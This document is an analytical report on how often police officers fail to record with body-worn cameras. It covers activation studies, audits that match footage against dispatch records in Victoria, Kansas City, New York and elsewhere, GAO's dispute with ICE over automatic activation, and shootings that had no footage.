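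A 2013 pilot in one Phoenix precinct showed a similar pattern, according to CrimeSolutions. Officers recorded 39.0 per cent of violent incidents, 26.5 per cent of property incidents and 6.5 per cent of traffic incidents. If they had handled equal numbers of violent and traffic incidents, the footage would have contained six violent incidents for every traffic incident. *The Achilles heel of Police Body-Worn Cameras* (Katz and Huff, 2022) later examined 146,601 incidents across the city. By then the gap had narrowed, with officers recording about 75 per cent of violent and property incidents, and 60 per cent of stops and other calls.

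The largest recent study, *To activate, or not to activate?* (Oglesby-Neal, Peterson and Lawrence, 2024), analysed more than a million "officer-events" involving 1,052 officers in Milwaukee. Officers recorded 41.5 per cent of calls for service and 44.1 per cent of activities they began themselves. These are not compliance rates, because some unrecorded events may have involved no contact with the public. Officers recorded more often when a call concerned a crime against a person, and when the event ended in a warning, citation, detention or arrest. Among activities they began themselves, they recorded traffic stops the most, whereas the Phoenix pilot produced very little footage of traffic offences. An auditor can't assume that one department's pattern of gaps applies in another.

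These studies show that missing footage is not a random sample of police work. In the American data, officers record serious events more than routine ones. This bias seems unexpected given the early concerns, mentioned in *Activate Compliance* (Boivin, Poirier and D'Elia, 2022), that officers would leave their cameras off in awkward situations.

These findings offer limited reassurance because the studies classify events by what members of the public had done or how the event ended, not by how the officer behaved. An officer could record nearly every violent crime and still switch off the camera for the few encounters that would lead to a complaint. In a dataset of a million events, those few would barely change the averages.

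Dispatch records show how many traffic stops and assaults officers attended, so an auditor can give recorded traffic stops more weight to make up for the missing ones. This works if the recorded stops resemble the unrecorded ones. If officers are less likely to record the stops they handle badly, the weighted estimate will still be too favourable, and the auditor can't correct it from dispatch records, which don't show how well officers handled a stop.

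Recording rates vary even more between officers than between types of event. In Anaheim, officers' average rates over six months ranged from 0 to 72 per cent. Huff, White and colleagues (2024), in *An Officer-Level Examination of the Prevalence and Correlates...*, found a range from 0 to 88 per cent of calls among 149 officers who had received cameras in a randomised trial. The officers' demographics, assignments and performance explained little of the variation. In Phoenix, male officers recorded about 70 per cent of incidents and female officers 59 per cent. Rates there also varied by precinct, but officers who had volunteered for a camera were no more likely to use it than those who had to wear one. A department's average can look acceptable even if some officers never record, so identifying those officers requires calculating a rate for each one.

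Recording rates also change over time. Anaheim's average rose from 3 to 54 per cent in six months. The 149 officers in the later study followed three paths: some recorded less and less, some recorded more and then less, and some increased before tapering off. An auditor who looks only at the first few months of a programme could easily mistake a rate caused by early enthusiasm or confusion for the normal one.

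### Taking the decision away from the officer

Phoenix made one of the simplest changes by requiring officers to start recording earlier. At first they had to activate the camera when they made contact with a member of the public. In August 2017 the department announced that, from February 2018, they would have to activate it when they set out for a call. Katz and Huff found that officers recorded about 40 per cent of incidents under the old rule and 73 per cent under the new one. By 2022 the rate was about 90 per cent, according to Katz in *Study shows policy is largest factor for police camera participation* (Hahne, 2022).

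Requiring officers to start recording on the way to a call should make it harder for them to choose based on how the encounter is going, and easier to remember the camera. On the way, an officer knows only what the dispatcher has said, while an officer who decides on arrival already has some idea of what the encounter will be like and may be busy with it. However, nobody has shown that the rule made the remaining gaps in Phoenix more random.

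The rule may not have caused the rise from 40 to 73 per cent. The whole city changed rule at once, so no officers remained under the old one for comparison. The officers had only received their cameras in May 2017, so the lower figure comes from their first months of use, and Anaheim's officers improved greatly over a similar period. Supervision or publicity may also have changed. Katz and Huff say that their findings are not causal.

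The timing also makes the cause of the increase harder to identify. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *Departmental policies key to police officers' decisions to activate body-worn cameras* (2022) gives the increase as 315 per cent after the announcement and 295 per cent after the rule took effect. A rate of 40 per cent cannot rise by that much, so these are presumably changes in the odds, which roughly quadruple between 40 and 73 per cent. On those figures, all of the improvement came before the rule took effect. Officers may have started following it early, or they may have taken the announcement as a sign that the department had begun to care whether they recorded.

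In *Missing Police Body Camera Videos*, Fan coded the camera policies of major American cities and found that more than half specified no consequences for failing to record.

Automatic activation goes further by starting the camera without the officer. Police Chief Magazine's *The Evolution of Body-Worn Camera Technology Brings Policy-Based Automatic Recording* describes several triggers. A sensor can start the camera when an officer draws a gun, and the camera also recovers the previous two minutes of sound and video. Other triggers include a gunshot and the officer's arrival in an area the department has marked on a map, such as the scene of a shooting.

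There is very little measured evidence of what these triggers achieve. *Audit* (2025), a news article on Officer.com, reports that Atlanta police recorded 33 per cent of encounters in 2016–18 and 88 per cent in 2024, by which time the force had linked its cameras to firearms and emergency equipment. But this comparison cannot separate the effect of the triggers from the effects of everything else that changed in those years. A convincing test would give triggers to some officers at random and check both groups' recordings against dispatch records.

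Even a trigger that worked perfectly would cover only the events it detects. A holster sensor should capture most encounters in which an officer draws a gun, but none in which the officer uses only fists. Footage of the highest-stakes encounters would be more complete, but officers would still choose whether to record ordinary ones. The remaining bias would be easier to describe because the department would know what activates the trigger.

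Ariel and colleagues recommended recording the entire shift, which is the most complete way to remove officers' discretion. São Paulo's state police introduced cameras in 2020 with roughly that intention, according to Omega Research Foundation's *Police lethality rises in São Paulo amid declining support for Body-Worn Cameras* (2025). Innovations for Poverty Action's *Do Body-worn Cameras Change Police Behavior in Brazil?* summarises an evaluation covering 48 police precincts, which estimated that the cameras saved 104 lives in their first fourteen months. The evaluation was not a randomised trial, and its estimate is for the whole programme, so it does not separate the effect of continuous recording from that of having cameras at all. Omega reports that police killings later rose again as political support for the cameras weakened.

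## Audits that check video against dispatch records

Where officers still choose when to record, auditors have to find the encounters that weren't recorded. They can start from dispatch records, as the academic studies of activation did. Auditors usually want to know whether officers recorded when the rules required it, so they must also decide which of the dispatched jobs required video.

### Two checks in one city

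In *Police Body-Worn Camera Use Generally Follows Policy, Some Opportunities for Improvement* (2022), the Kansas City, Missouri, Office of the City Auditor checked a sample of videos and a separate sample of dispatches.

The auditors watched 98 videos and found 17 that did not cover the whole event. Six started late and 11 ended early, and none of those 11 included the spoken explanation that the policy requires. The auditors chose from existing videos, so this review could not have detected a call with no video.

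The auditors also drew 698 dispatches at random from the 102,569 in July and August 2021 and looked for the matching videos. They found no video for 137 of them, or 19.6 per cent, and the department could not explain why. The 95 per cent interval is 15.9 to 23.3 per cent, which implies that roughly 16,000 to 24,000 dispatches in those two months had no video.

Dispatch matching also does not require auditors to watch the videos, which is a practical advantage. Missouri law closes footage from active investigations to outsiders, including the auditors, so they could not watch a full cross-section of videos. To match a video to a dispatch, an auditor only needs to know who recorded it and when.

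For *Body-Worn Camera Compliance Audit Part 1* (2022), Aurora Internal Audit in Colorado watched 100 randomly selected videos, with no more than one from any officer. The sample covered many officers, but it had another limit of video reviews, which is that it could not include an officer who had recorded nothing during the period.

### How the Victorian auditors matched jobs to videos

VAGO took six steps to measure how often Victoria Police officers failed to record:

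1. The auditors obtained 228,144 camera metadata records and 228,321 job records for March 2021. They chose that month because it was fairly ordinary and came after the latest change to the activation rules.
2. They cleaned the job data and allowed a time buffer around each job. The dispatch, the officers' arrival, the events they filmed and their later updates to the job record could all have different times.
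3. They split each job into separate records, one for each officer who attended.
4. After consulting the force, they removed types of job that did not seem to involve public contact that officers had to record.
5. They drew 140 of the remaining jobs at random. These had 308 officer attendances.
6. They looked for possible matches, checked them manually, and worked with the force to match every record they could.

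Only about half of the video files carried a dispatch ID, so the auditors couldn't rely on IDs to join the two lists, and the width of the time buffer matters. A buffer that is too narrow leaves real recordings unmatched and makes officers look worse than they are, while one that is too wide allows footage from an officer's next job to be matched to the current one. The manual checks should have caught many errors of both kinds.

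Step 4 gave the audited force some influence over the test. Kansas City's auditors also relied on police explanations when they excluded cancelled calls and units without cameras. Auditors can hardly avoid relying on the police, who know best what their own job codes mean, but a force could use this influence to get awkward jobs excluded. Publishing the full list of excluded job types would let outsiders judge whether the exclusions were justified.

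VAGO found that officers failed to record in 16.4 per cent of the attendances where the rules required it (95 per cent interval 12.2 to 21.8 per cent). In 9.9 per cent of jobs, no attending officer recorded anything (interval 5.6 to 16.7 per cent). An investigator will usually care more about the 9.9 per cent, because one officer's footage can make up for a colleague's missing footage.

Officers seem to have made up for their colleagues' missing videos less often than one might expect. If two officers attend a job and each independently has a 16.4 per cent chance of not recording, both will fail to record only 2.7 per cent of the time. Jobs with a single officer could explain some of the gap between 2.7 and 9.9 per cent, but VAGO says that officers usually patrol in groups of two or more. Partners therefore probably tended to miss the same jobs. They may have followed each other's lead, or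 agreed that a job didn't need a video. Some of those jobs may not have needed one, in which case step 4 should have removed them.

The 16.4 per cent figure probably understates how often officers broke the activation rules, because VAGO tested only whether a recording existed. An officer who started recording late would still have passed. The intervals allow for chance in the selection of 140 jobs, but not for errors in matching, mistaken exclusions or differences between March and other months.

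Victoria Police had taken more than three years to build its camera dashboard because it struggled to find a list of encounters to compare the footage with. The Victorian Auditor-General's Office (VAGO) recommended a monitoring tool that included such a list, and the force accepted this "in principle". The force was also considering adding job records to the dashboard.

### Why comparing totals is not enough

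Comparing only the number of videos with the number of jobs would have been badly misleading in Victoria, though it takes less work. The two totals for March 2021 differ by only 177, less than 0.1 per cent, even though about one in ten jobs that needed a video had none.

In Kansas City, too, the total number of videos would not have revealed that footage was missing. Officers recorded an average of 1,742 videos a day between May and August 2021, or about 108,000 over the two months of the dispatch sample. That is more than the 102,569 dispatches in the sample, but a fifth of those dispatches had no video.

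Extra videos of some jobs hide missing videos of others. Several officers may film the same incident, and one officer may stop and restart recording. Kansas City officers also film a short test at the start of each shift, and 12 of the 98 videos that the auditors watched should have carried the "video check" label.

Even so, the Kansas City auditors recommended that the police compare the two numbers and investigate large discrepancies. Aurora's auditors recommended a minimum ratio of videos to calls, which the department could monitor on a dashboard from its camera supplier, Axon. A sudden fall in that ratio would be a useful warning, and separate ratios for each officer could reveal one who hardly ever records, but a good ratio is not evidence that the required videos exist.

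An auditor who matches videos to dispatch records too soon will count some late uploads as failures to record, because a video still on an undocked camera looks the same as one that was never made. About 7 per cent of Kansas City's cameras were docked late, so their videos uploaded at least 24 hours after recording. In the Special Operations division, more than half of videos uploaded that late. An auditor who searches only the footage still in storage will also count properly deleted videos as missing. Metadata that survives deletion, as Victoria's does, solves that problem.

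### New York's missing files

In October 2025, New York City's comptroller, the elected official who audits city agencies, published *NYPD Does Not Comply with FOIL Obligations for Body Worn Camera Footage*, a review of the police department's camera programme. According to the review, the department could find no file for 4,319 dispatches, or 36 per cent of those checked. The review also covered slow responses to public requests for footage under the state's Freedom of Information Law (FOIL).

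The department had 7,797 videos for the roughly 12,100 items. In 1,436 of those videos, or 18 per cent, the officer had started recording late or stopped early. Nearly half of the items therefore had either no video or an incomplete one.

The 36 per cent is a rate of missing files, not of failures to activate a camera, since some videos may have been recorded but mislabelled or never uploaded. The figure may also include dispatches that didn't require a recording. The NYC Comptroller's *NYPD's Oversight of the Body-Worn Camera Program* (2025) recommends that future dispatch reviews replace such cases with others. If the 12,100 items included many of them, the true rate of non-compliance was probably lower than 36 per cent.

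Under the same recommendation, the department would set the number, frequency and sampling plan of its dispatch reviews. Without a known sampling plan, nobody can calculate a confidence interval for the 36 per cent, as VAGO did for its results, or safely apply the figure to the whole city. Still, 4,319 missing files is a large number, and the department agreed to investigate why activation rates were lower in some boroughs and precincts.

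The department's routine checks start from existing videos, so they could not have found these gaps. Each month, sergeants in every precinct are supposed to pick five of their officers' videos at random, watch them and fill in a self-inspection worksheet. The comptroller's staff asked for 165 months of these inspections, and the department could not produce 87 of them.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

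Each audit used a different denominator, so ranking the results, which would put New York last, would be misleading. In Victoria, for example, VAGO obtained 16.4 per cent by counting officers and 9.9 per cent by counting jobs, using the same footage from the same month.

Kansas City counted dispatches and appears to have treated each unit sent to a call as a separate one. That would make its 19.6 per cent more comparable with Victoria's 16.4 per cent than with the 9.9 per cent. Even then, the intervals for those two figures overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance.

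The rule for excluding calls can matter even more. Aurora's auditors picked 20 calls at random and read the notes on each to decide whether a video should exist. They concluded that 12 calls should have had one, but two of those did not. In one, an officer met a partly dressed person who refused help. In the other, an officer went to an abandoned stolen car.

The auditors could not decide whether another call required video, because the officer had only phoned the person who reported the problem and the policy did not cover phone calls. These decisions can affect the officer, since under Aurora's policy investigators may infer misconduct from footage that is missing in violation of state law.

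Two failures out of 12 is 17 per cent, but a standard 95 per cent interval for a sample this small runs from about 2 to 48 per cent. The auditors sensibly said they could not tell whether the problem was department-wide. Their sample is more useful as a warning about exclusions, since 8 of the 20 calls were left out because they did not clearly need a video.

Suppose a force attends 1,000 jobs. Officers record none of the 200 jobs they have no duty to record, and they fail to record 150 of the other 800. An auditor who counts every job will report that 35 per cent have no video. An auditor who first removes the 200 will report 19 per cent. These rates are close to the figures for New York and Kansas City, but here both describe the same officers on the same day.

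A force can also improve its compliance rate without recording more video, by reducing the number of calls that officers must record. Kansas City's police managers told the auditors that they were considering narrowing the list of such calls because the videos required by the existing policy would take up too much storage.

The share of police encounters recorded in Atlanta rose from 33 per cent in 2016–18 to 88 per cent in 2024. When the city's auditors published the earlier figure, only about half of the sworn officers had cameras, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. If that audit included encounters attended by officers without cameras, some of the improvement came from handing out more cameras. Including those encounters is reasonable for measuring how much police work is on video, but not for measuring whether officers obey the rules.

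Atlanta's 88 per cent figure includes encounters that were only partly recorded. *Audit* reports that officers started late or stopped early about 20 per cent of the time, which leaves roughly 70 per cent of encounters with a full recording.

Philadelphia's police oversight commission also found a rate of 88 per cent, according to Axios' *Philly police watchdog's body cam audit shows progress* (2025). But the commission examined only 73 cases, all from one district that public defenders had reported for repeated failures to record. Nearly 40 per cent of the recordings started late or ended early. The matching rates are therefore little help in judging which city's officers use their cameras better.

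Phoenix police officers failed to activate a camera in one in 25 of the encounters since 2021 in which they injured or killed someone, according to an analysis of the department's force data by the Howard Center, a journalism programme, in Cronkite News (2025). This looks like the best result, but it is not comparable to a rate for all dispatches because officers tend to record serious events more than routine ones.

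| Place and period | What the rate counts | Share without video |
|---|---|---|
| Victoria, March 2021 | Officer attendances that required a recording | 16.4% |
| Victoria, March 2021 | Jobs that required a recording | 9.9%, from any officer |
| Kansas City, July–August 2021 | Dispatches, after exclusions | 19.6% |
| Aurora, April–July 2022 | Calls that auditors judged to need a video | 2 of 12 |
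| Atlanta, 2024 | Encounters | 12% |
| New York, review published in 2025 | Dispatches, perhaps including some that needed no video | 36%, no file found |
| Philadelphia, audit published in 2025 | Cases in one district | 12% |
| Phoenix, since 2021 | Encounters in which police injured or killed someone | 4% |

These methods are best suited to comparing one force's results over time, provided that the auditors use the same list and the same exclusions each time.

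Even a sound overall rate of missing video doesn't show which kinds of dispatches lack it. Of the 137 Kansas City dispatches without video, 56 had one of the two highest danger ratings and 24 were incidents that officers had started themselves. Without the number of sampled dispatches at each danger level, a reader can't tell whether dangerous calls were more likely than minor ones to lack video. The auditors could have published the number sampled alongside the number without video with almost no extra work.

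### Evidence from the camera itself

A camera's own data can reveal some gaps without a list of encounters. Phoenix uses power-cycling data, which record when a camera turns off and on. A patrol officer's camera should normally stay on all shift, so an unexplained hour without power is worth investigating even if the dispatch system has no job for the officer then.

A camera can be on without recording, so an officer who leaves it in standby all day will have a perfect power record and no footage. A camera can also lose power for innocent reasons, such as a flat battery. Power data are therefore more useful for deciding where to look than for measuring compliance.

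A video can also indicate what the camera was doing before the recording started. In Aurora, 37 of the 100 videos lacked the required thirty-second pre-event buffer. This suggests that many of those cameras had been asleep or off until shortly before the officer pressed the button, although under the policy they should be buffering during normal use. The auditors warned that this could also affect whether the automatic triggers worked.

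Power data and dispatch matching can both miss a camera that falls off, because a camera lying on the ground still has power and its video still matches the dispatch record. ABC15 reported that the cameras of all three main officers fell off early in a violent arrest in Phoenix in late 2024. The footage showed only glimpses of the force they used, so nobody knows how many times they struck the man. The Phoenix police told ABC15 that they did not track how often cameras fell off and did not consider it a concern.

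### The dispute over automatic activation at ICE

Auditors can match footage to other records only if the rules say clearly what officers must record and the records are easy to connect. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had difficulty with both. *Federal Law Enforcement*, released in October 2026 by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examines the camera programmes at two Department of Homeland Security (DHS) agencies, ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP).

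*ICE says no to automatic body-cams* (Walker, 2026) reports that staff at six of the ten sites GAO reviewed were unsure when they had to record, including during vehicle searches, interviews in custody and the transport of detainees. Some described camera use as "up to interpretation". *ICE rejects suggestion that its officers wear body cameras that automatically activate* (Santana, 2026) reports that staff at one ICE office had completed their training but had not begun using the cameras because they did not know when they were supposed to.

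This confusion would undermine audits as well as recording. If it's unclear whether officers must record a vehicle search, an auditor can't tell whether an unrecorded search is a violation. GAO found that most offices in the two agencies had no guidance on using cameras in their particular kind of work.

ICE relies on officers to start recording and on supervisors to check that they did. But programme officials told GAO that it would not be "reasonable to expect" supervisors to confirm every activation, according to *ICE's Body Cameras Have an Off Switch* (Manríquez, 2026), an article in a newsletter critical of the agency. The officials cited the volume of footage and case-management systems that do not connect to the video system. Supervisors therefore had no automatic comparison to show which operations lacked footage. The agencies also review footage every month, but to check that it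 is in the right category. ICE issued no written reprimands for camera violations between the start of its programme and September 2025, but this is poor evidence that officers complied, because supervisors had no easy way to detect missing footage.

GAO recommended that ICE add controls, such as automatic activation when an officer draws a weapon or turns on emergency lights. CBP already used such triggers. ICE had cameras from the same supplier, and Manríquez reports that automatic activation had met expectations in tests by DHS's science office.

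DHS accepted GAO's six other recommendations but rejected this one. It argued that routine movement could accidentally turn on the cameras, which might then record informants, victims or people protesting lawfully. In its view, the "privacy, evidentiary, and operational risks" outweighed the benefits. It also pointed out that officers must already turn on their cameras at the start of planned operations.

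GAO replied that DHS had offered no other safeguard against missed recordings and had not named any setting in which automatic activation would be acceptable. It kept the recommendation open, arguing that automatic activation would help most in unplanned incidents that occur away from sensitive operations and end in the use of force.

The privacy concern is legitimate, particularly for undercover work, because accidentally recording an informant could do serious harm. But it is a better argument for limiting the triggers than for rejecting them. ICE could switch them off for undercover teams and keep them for officers making arrests. The concern is also weaker for a holster sensor than for one that responds to emergency lights, because an officer who has just drawn a gun is seldom talking with a source. The duty to record planned operations doesn't address GAO's point about unplanned ones.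 A count of accidental activations at CBP would help show how serious the risk is.

GAO's recommendation would still leave officers to decide whether to record many encounters. In Kansas City, cameras could start automatically when an officer turned on the patrol car's lights, drove faster than 80 miles an hour or crashed, but a fifth of dispatches still had no video. ICE would therefore need clear rules and a list of encounters even if it adopted automatic triggers.

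ICE's footage also had a more basic gap, because many of its officers had no camera. Manríquez reports that the agency had about 4,800 cameras in the field in April 2026, while its acting director had told lawmakers in March that it had about 13,000 agents. DHS said that every field office had cameras by 5 August but that training was still under way in October. An audit limited to officers with cameras could have found perfect compliance while most of the agency's work went unfilmed.

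### Encounters that never reach dispatch

Matching video to dispatch records cannot reveal an encounter that is missing from those records. The call centre creates an entry when someone calls for help, and the officer has little control over that. When an officer stops someone in the street, there may be an entry only if the officer reports the stop. Kansas City's sample included incidents that officers started themselves, but only those in the dispatch records.

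This weakness is most serious when an officer has something to hide, because the officer can leave the camera off and not report the stop. Dispatch matching is therefore stronger evidence about calls from the public than about stops that officers initiate.

Checking videos against dispatch records, as well as dispatch records against videos, would find some of the missing dispatch entries, such as a street stop that was filmed but never logged as a job. VAGO sampled jobs and looked for matching videos, so its published rates do not measure how often entries are missing from the dispatch list. Checking in both directions would still miss an encounter that appears in neither record.

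To find those encounters, auditors need a list that comes from someone other than the police. The New York comptroller's staff used complaints from the public to test another set of police records, the reports that officers must complete whenever they use force. They selected 25 incidents in which the city's civilian complaints board had upheld an allegation of excessive force. The department agreed that 17 of them required a report, but nobody had prepared one for four of those 17.

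The sample is small and covers only incidents that led to a successful complaint, so it cannot be used to estimate a rate for the whole department. But it shows that officers' reports can omit the incidents that matter most. If an auditor had used those reports as the list of encounters that needed video, the audit would have missed 4 of the 17 incidents and given no sign that they existed.

The comptroller also recommended looking for missing force reports by reviewing a sample of footage from stops and other investigative encounters. The department agreed to the other 12 recommendations but said only that it would consider this one.

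## Shootings and other critical incidents with no footage

A police shooting or a death in custody normally leads to an investigation that identifies the officers present. Auditors can then check each officer's camera without a dispatch list. Critical incidents (shootings, deaths, serious injuries and other major uses of force) are therefore the easiest events to check for missing video, as long as someone reported them.

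### Audits limited to serious force

The Los Angeles police inspector general reviewed all 53 serious uses of force that the civilian Police Commission ruled on in the year to 8 June 2021, according to the LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Archived OIG Reports*. Hey SoCal's *Nearly 20% of LAPD bodycam usage 'inconsistent' with policy* lists 33 shootings and nine unintentional discharges among them, and most of the others put someone in hospital.

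The Los Angeles Times' *22% of LAPD officers failed to promptly activate body cameras* reports that 218 of 262 substantially involved officers had a camera and a duty to activate it. Seven never turned it on, and another 41 started late without justification. Together they make up 22 per cent of the 218, but those who recorded nothing make up only 3 per cent.

Hey SoCal reports that seven incidents went unrecorded, but the 22 per cent figure can be right only if the seven were officers. Each incident involved an average of about four officers who should have been recording, so if the seven were officers, they may all have had colleagues who were filming.

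The Los Angeles Times reports that 51 of the recordings that did exist, or 24 per cent, lacked the full two-minute buffer, in all but one case because the camera had been off. Thirty-three of the officers whose cameras had been off were in the field, where the rules required them to keep their cameras on. A short buffer is a particular problem in a shooting, because officers often use force before they think to start recording.

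Two years later, the newspaper's reporters examined 37 police shootings that had gone before the commission over the previous year. In 25 of them, or 68 per cent, at least one substantially involved officer had broken the camera rules (Los Angeles Times, *Internal LAPD reports show body camera misuse more widespread than chief alleges*, 2023). This figure and the earlier 22 per cent don't show that compliance got worse, because the new figure counts incidents instead of officers. If four officers attend an incident and each independently has a 22 per cent chance of breaking the rules, at least one will do so 63 per cent of the time. The reporters also counted officers who stopped recording early.

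Toronto's police audited their own cameras in June 2023, a year after issuing them to all frontline officers. Two academics, Christopher Schneider and Erick Laming, describe the results in an opinion article for rabble.ca, a Canadian news site. The auditors reviewed 254 recordings, 74 of them from incidents in which officers used force. In six of the 74, or 8 per cent, they judged that an officer had no justification for failing to activate a camera. They also found unjustified muting eight times, early switch-offs eight times and an obstructed lens six times.

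The auditors found 21 unjustified failures to activate in the whole sample. If the six force cases are among them, the rate for the other 180 recordings was also about 8 per cent, so the sample does not show that officers were more likely to leave cameras off when they used force. But it contained only recordings, so it could not include a use of force that nobody filmed.

Toronto police said officers were still learning to use the cameras. Schneider and Laming reply that blocking a lens or switching off a camera suggests wrongdoing, not inexperience. That seems too strong as a general rule, since a jacket can cover a lens by accident. But inexperience is not a good explanation for every case.

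### Three gaps and how they came to light

In July 2017, a Minneapolis police officer shot and killed Justine Ruszczyk Damond, who had called 911 to report a possible assault behind her home. None of the officers at the scene had a camera turned on, according to WCCO's *Audit Reveals How Mpls. Police Are Using Body Cameras*. The gap became public almost immediately because people expected to see a video.

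Witnesses had to make up for the missing footage. At the officer's trial in 2019, the jury heard from him and from his partner, who had been beside him in the patrol car. It convicted him of murder and manslaughter, though Minnesota's supreme court later overturned the murder conviction. The prosecutors were able to bring a case without footage, but they had to rely heavily on the account of the partner, who had not recorded the shooting either.

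Shortly after the shooting, the city's new police chief required officers to turn on their cameras for every call. WCCO reports that a city audit found camera use had risen by about 150 per cent, but also found continuing failures to follow and enforce the rules. As in Phoenix, the new rule may not explain the whole increase, since officers had also just seen how much attention a missing video could attract.

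On 7 July 2026, an ICE officer in Houston shot and killed Lorenzo Salgado Araujo, a Mexican homebuilder, after agents tried to pull over his work van. Two days later DHS said the agents had no body cameras, according to WPLG's *Federal agents at scene of ICE shooting in Houston* (2026). CBS News' *Man fatally shot by ICE in Houston was not intended target* reports that the Houston field office had not yet received any. The agents therefore had no choice about whether to record. A DHS spokesperson blamed the lack of cameras on "back-to-back Democrat shutdowns", meaning lapses in government funding.

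The shutdowns may have added to the delay, but they do not explain all of it. NPR's *ICE says it has enough body cameras now* reports that in 2024 ICE expected to have cameras throughout the agency by September 2025. ICE had already missed that date when the 43-day shutdown began in October. In February 2026, officials told lawmakers that it had 3,000 cameras for 13,000 officers. In July, ICE officers in Maine also shot and killed Johan Sebastián Durán Guerrero, and they too had no cameras on.

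ICE called the Houston shooting self-defence. The main evidence challenging that account came from passengers in the van. *Lorenzo Salgado Araujo’s passengers dispute ICE’s account of his fatal shooting* (Seward, 2026) reports that three passengers, whom ICE had detained, disputed the account through an attorney. *ICE shooting passengers say agents rammed van before firing* (García, Kriel and Nguyen, 2026) describes handwritten statements by two of the three, who wrote that Salgado Araujo had never threatened the agents and that the agents rammed the van before one agent fired.

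Both sides have a stake in the outcome. Damage to the vehicles might help show whether the agents rammed the van, but would show much less about whether the driver threatened anyone. Video from even one agent's camera might have answered both questions.

In a much less serious encounter in Los Angeles in December 2022, gang officers from the Mission Division stopped a motorist, who complained that they had searched the car without consent or probable cause. According to the Los Angeles Times, the internal investigation found other cases in which the division's gang officers had switched off their cameras or failed to document stops. Allegations of theft followed, and the FBI opened its own investigation.

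When officers neither film nor document a stop, the driver's memory may be the only independent record, and it helps an auditor only if the driver complains.

### Recorded but withheld

On 24 January 2026, a Border Patrol agent and a CBP officer shot and killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, according to MPR News' *The fatal shooting of Alex Pretti*. This time the CBP officers' cameras were recording, and NPR reports that the footage contradicted the Trump administration's initial account of his death.

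The passengers in Houston had only their word to contradict the government's account, but in Minneapolis the contradicting evidence came from the government's own equipment, which is much harder to dismiss as self-interested. By August, Pretti's family was no longer mainly arguing about what had happened. Michael Pretti told MPR News that "the videos are pretty clear" and that the family wanted accountability.

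Local prosecutors struggled to get evidence, including body-camera video, from three January shootings by immigration agents in Minneapolis. Reuters' *Trump officials turn over withheld evidence in Renee Good, Alex Pretti killings* (2026) reports that the federal government handed it over in July, after six months of discussions, jurisdictional disputes and a lawsuit. The county attorney had already charged an ICE agent over one of the shootings, which the victim survived. The charges included falsely reporting a crime.

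The dispute over access continued after the handover. Keller and Thompson (2026) report in *Alex Pretti's parents call on feds to share evidence* that in late October Pretti's parents were still pressing federal authorities to share evidence.

A family or local prosecutor who has no video may not be able to tell whether the agency is withholding footage or its officers never recorded any. A court can order the agency to release existing footage, which will be as informative as it was on the first day, but no order can produce video that was never recorded. A list of which cameras recorded, and when, would let outsiders distinguish the two cases without disclosing any images. They would still need a way to confirm that the list was complete.

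### The gaps nobody looks for

The Damond, Houston and Mission gaps became known because a death or a complaint drew attention to the encounter. Utah had a larger gap that was discovered only when someone needed footage for a criminal case. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project's *Failure to activate* describes how a lieutenant in the Unified Police Department found no video for a case in which a suspect had confessed to arson and attempted homicide. The officer, Mario Widdowson, had uploaded no videos in the first three months of 2023 and had failed to turn on his camera 103 times.

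Someone searched for one missing video because it was important and discovered that the others were missing too. A monthly count of each officer's uploads would have revealed the problem much sooner, with almost no effort.

Many gaps in footage can go unnoticed. Suppose a force makes 10,000 routine stops and has 20 shootings in a year. Officers fail to record 15 per cent of the stops and 5 per cent of the shootings, so 1,500 stops and one shooting have no video. If every shooting leads to an investigation but only one unrecorded stop in 500 does, the public will learn that video is missing for one shooting and three stops, but not for the other 1,497 stops.

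A list of known cases therefore makes missing footage look rarer than it is, and more concentrated in deadly encounters. Rates from critical incidents can also mislead. Only 3 per cent of the Los Angeles officers recorded nothing, compared with 16.4 per cent of officer attendances in Victoria. The places and definitions differ, but the gap fits the activation studies, which suggest that American officers tend to record serious events more than routine ones. An auditor who applied the shooting rate to ordinary police work would probably underestimate how much footage is missing.

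Searching officers' own reports for admissions does not solve this problem. A confidential report by Los Angeles police commanders, which the Los Angeles Times obtained, compared four stations. Auditors had found camera violations at the three stations where officers had written down why they did not record. They found none at the fourth, Foothill, where officers had written no explanations. The commanders suspected that the auditors had missed violations there.

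The commanders also predicted that officers would stop writing these explanations if supervisors began investigating them. This is a serious weakness in any audit that relies on admissions, because officers who admit a failure attract scrutiny while those who stay silent appear to have a clean record. After the Mission scandal, the department instead ordered more frequent spot checks of video, which the newspaper's sources said had found scores of new violations.

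### What happened to the officers

Unified fired Widdowson only after years of other measures. Between 2019 and 2023 he received at least four formal warnings, two corrective action plans and about 180 hours of unpaid suspension, for late reports as well as camera failures. About six months after the firing, he began working for another Utah police department.

His dismissal was unusual. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project sent nearly 170 records requests to 48 agencies and found 25 officers with disciplinary records for camera violations between January 2019 and June 2025. Most received a formal reprimand. Only two lost their jobs over offences that included camera violations, and both later found work in law enforcement. The other, Brandon Lyman, had turned on his camera only seven times in three months, once by accident, while on a corrective action plan.

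The low total of twenty-five officers in six and a half years probably reflects how seldom departments checked more than how well officers complied, since only eight of the 35 camera policies that the journalists reviewed set out specific audit procedures. A spokesperson for one of the departments argued that such cases show accountability is working, because the department had found and corrected the problems. That may be true of the cases it found.

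Suffolk County, New York, has better figures on violations than on discipline. Its Human Rights Commission monitors the police department's internal investigations. *Suffolk officers fail to comply with body camera policies in increasing numbers* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reports that officers broke the camera rules in 83 of 268 cases (31 per cent) in the commission's 2024–25 report and in 179 of 336 (53 per cent) in the next one. Muting the sound was the most common violation in both years.

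The president of the police union objected that the 179 cases came from tens of thousands of interactions, and that officers sometimes have to switch off their cameras. His second point is reasonable, but the first assumes that cameras worked properly in every interaction the commission did not examine. The 53 per cent figure does not describe the whole force either, because internal investigations are not a random sample of police work.

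Closer checking may account for part of the increase. The police commissioner told O'Keeffe that the department had expanded its reviews and officers now have to hold down the mute button, so they can't forget to turn the sound back on. The button change is likely to prevent accidental muting more reliably than another warning would. The commissioner also said violations had led to discipline "when appropriate". A local advocacy group requested the disciplinary records in 2025 and again in 2026, but the department had not produced them.

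The Houston shooting was not filmed because of a decision about which offices got cameras first, so ICE had no officer to reprimand for the missing footage. ICE had issued no written reprimands by September 2025.

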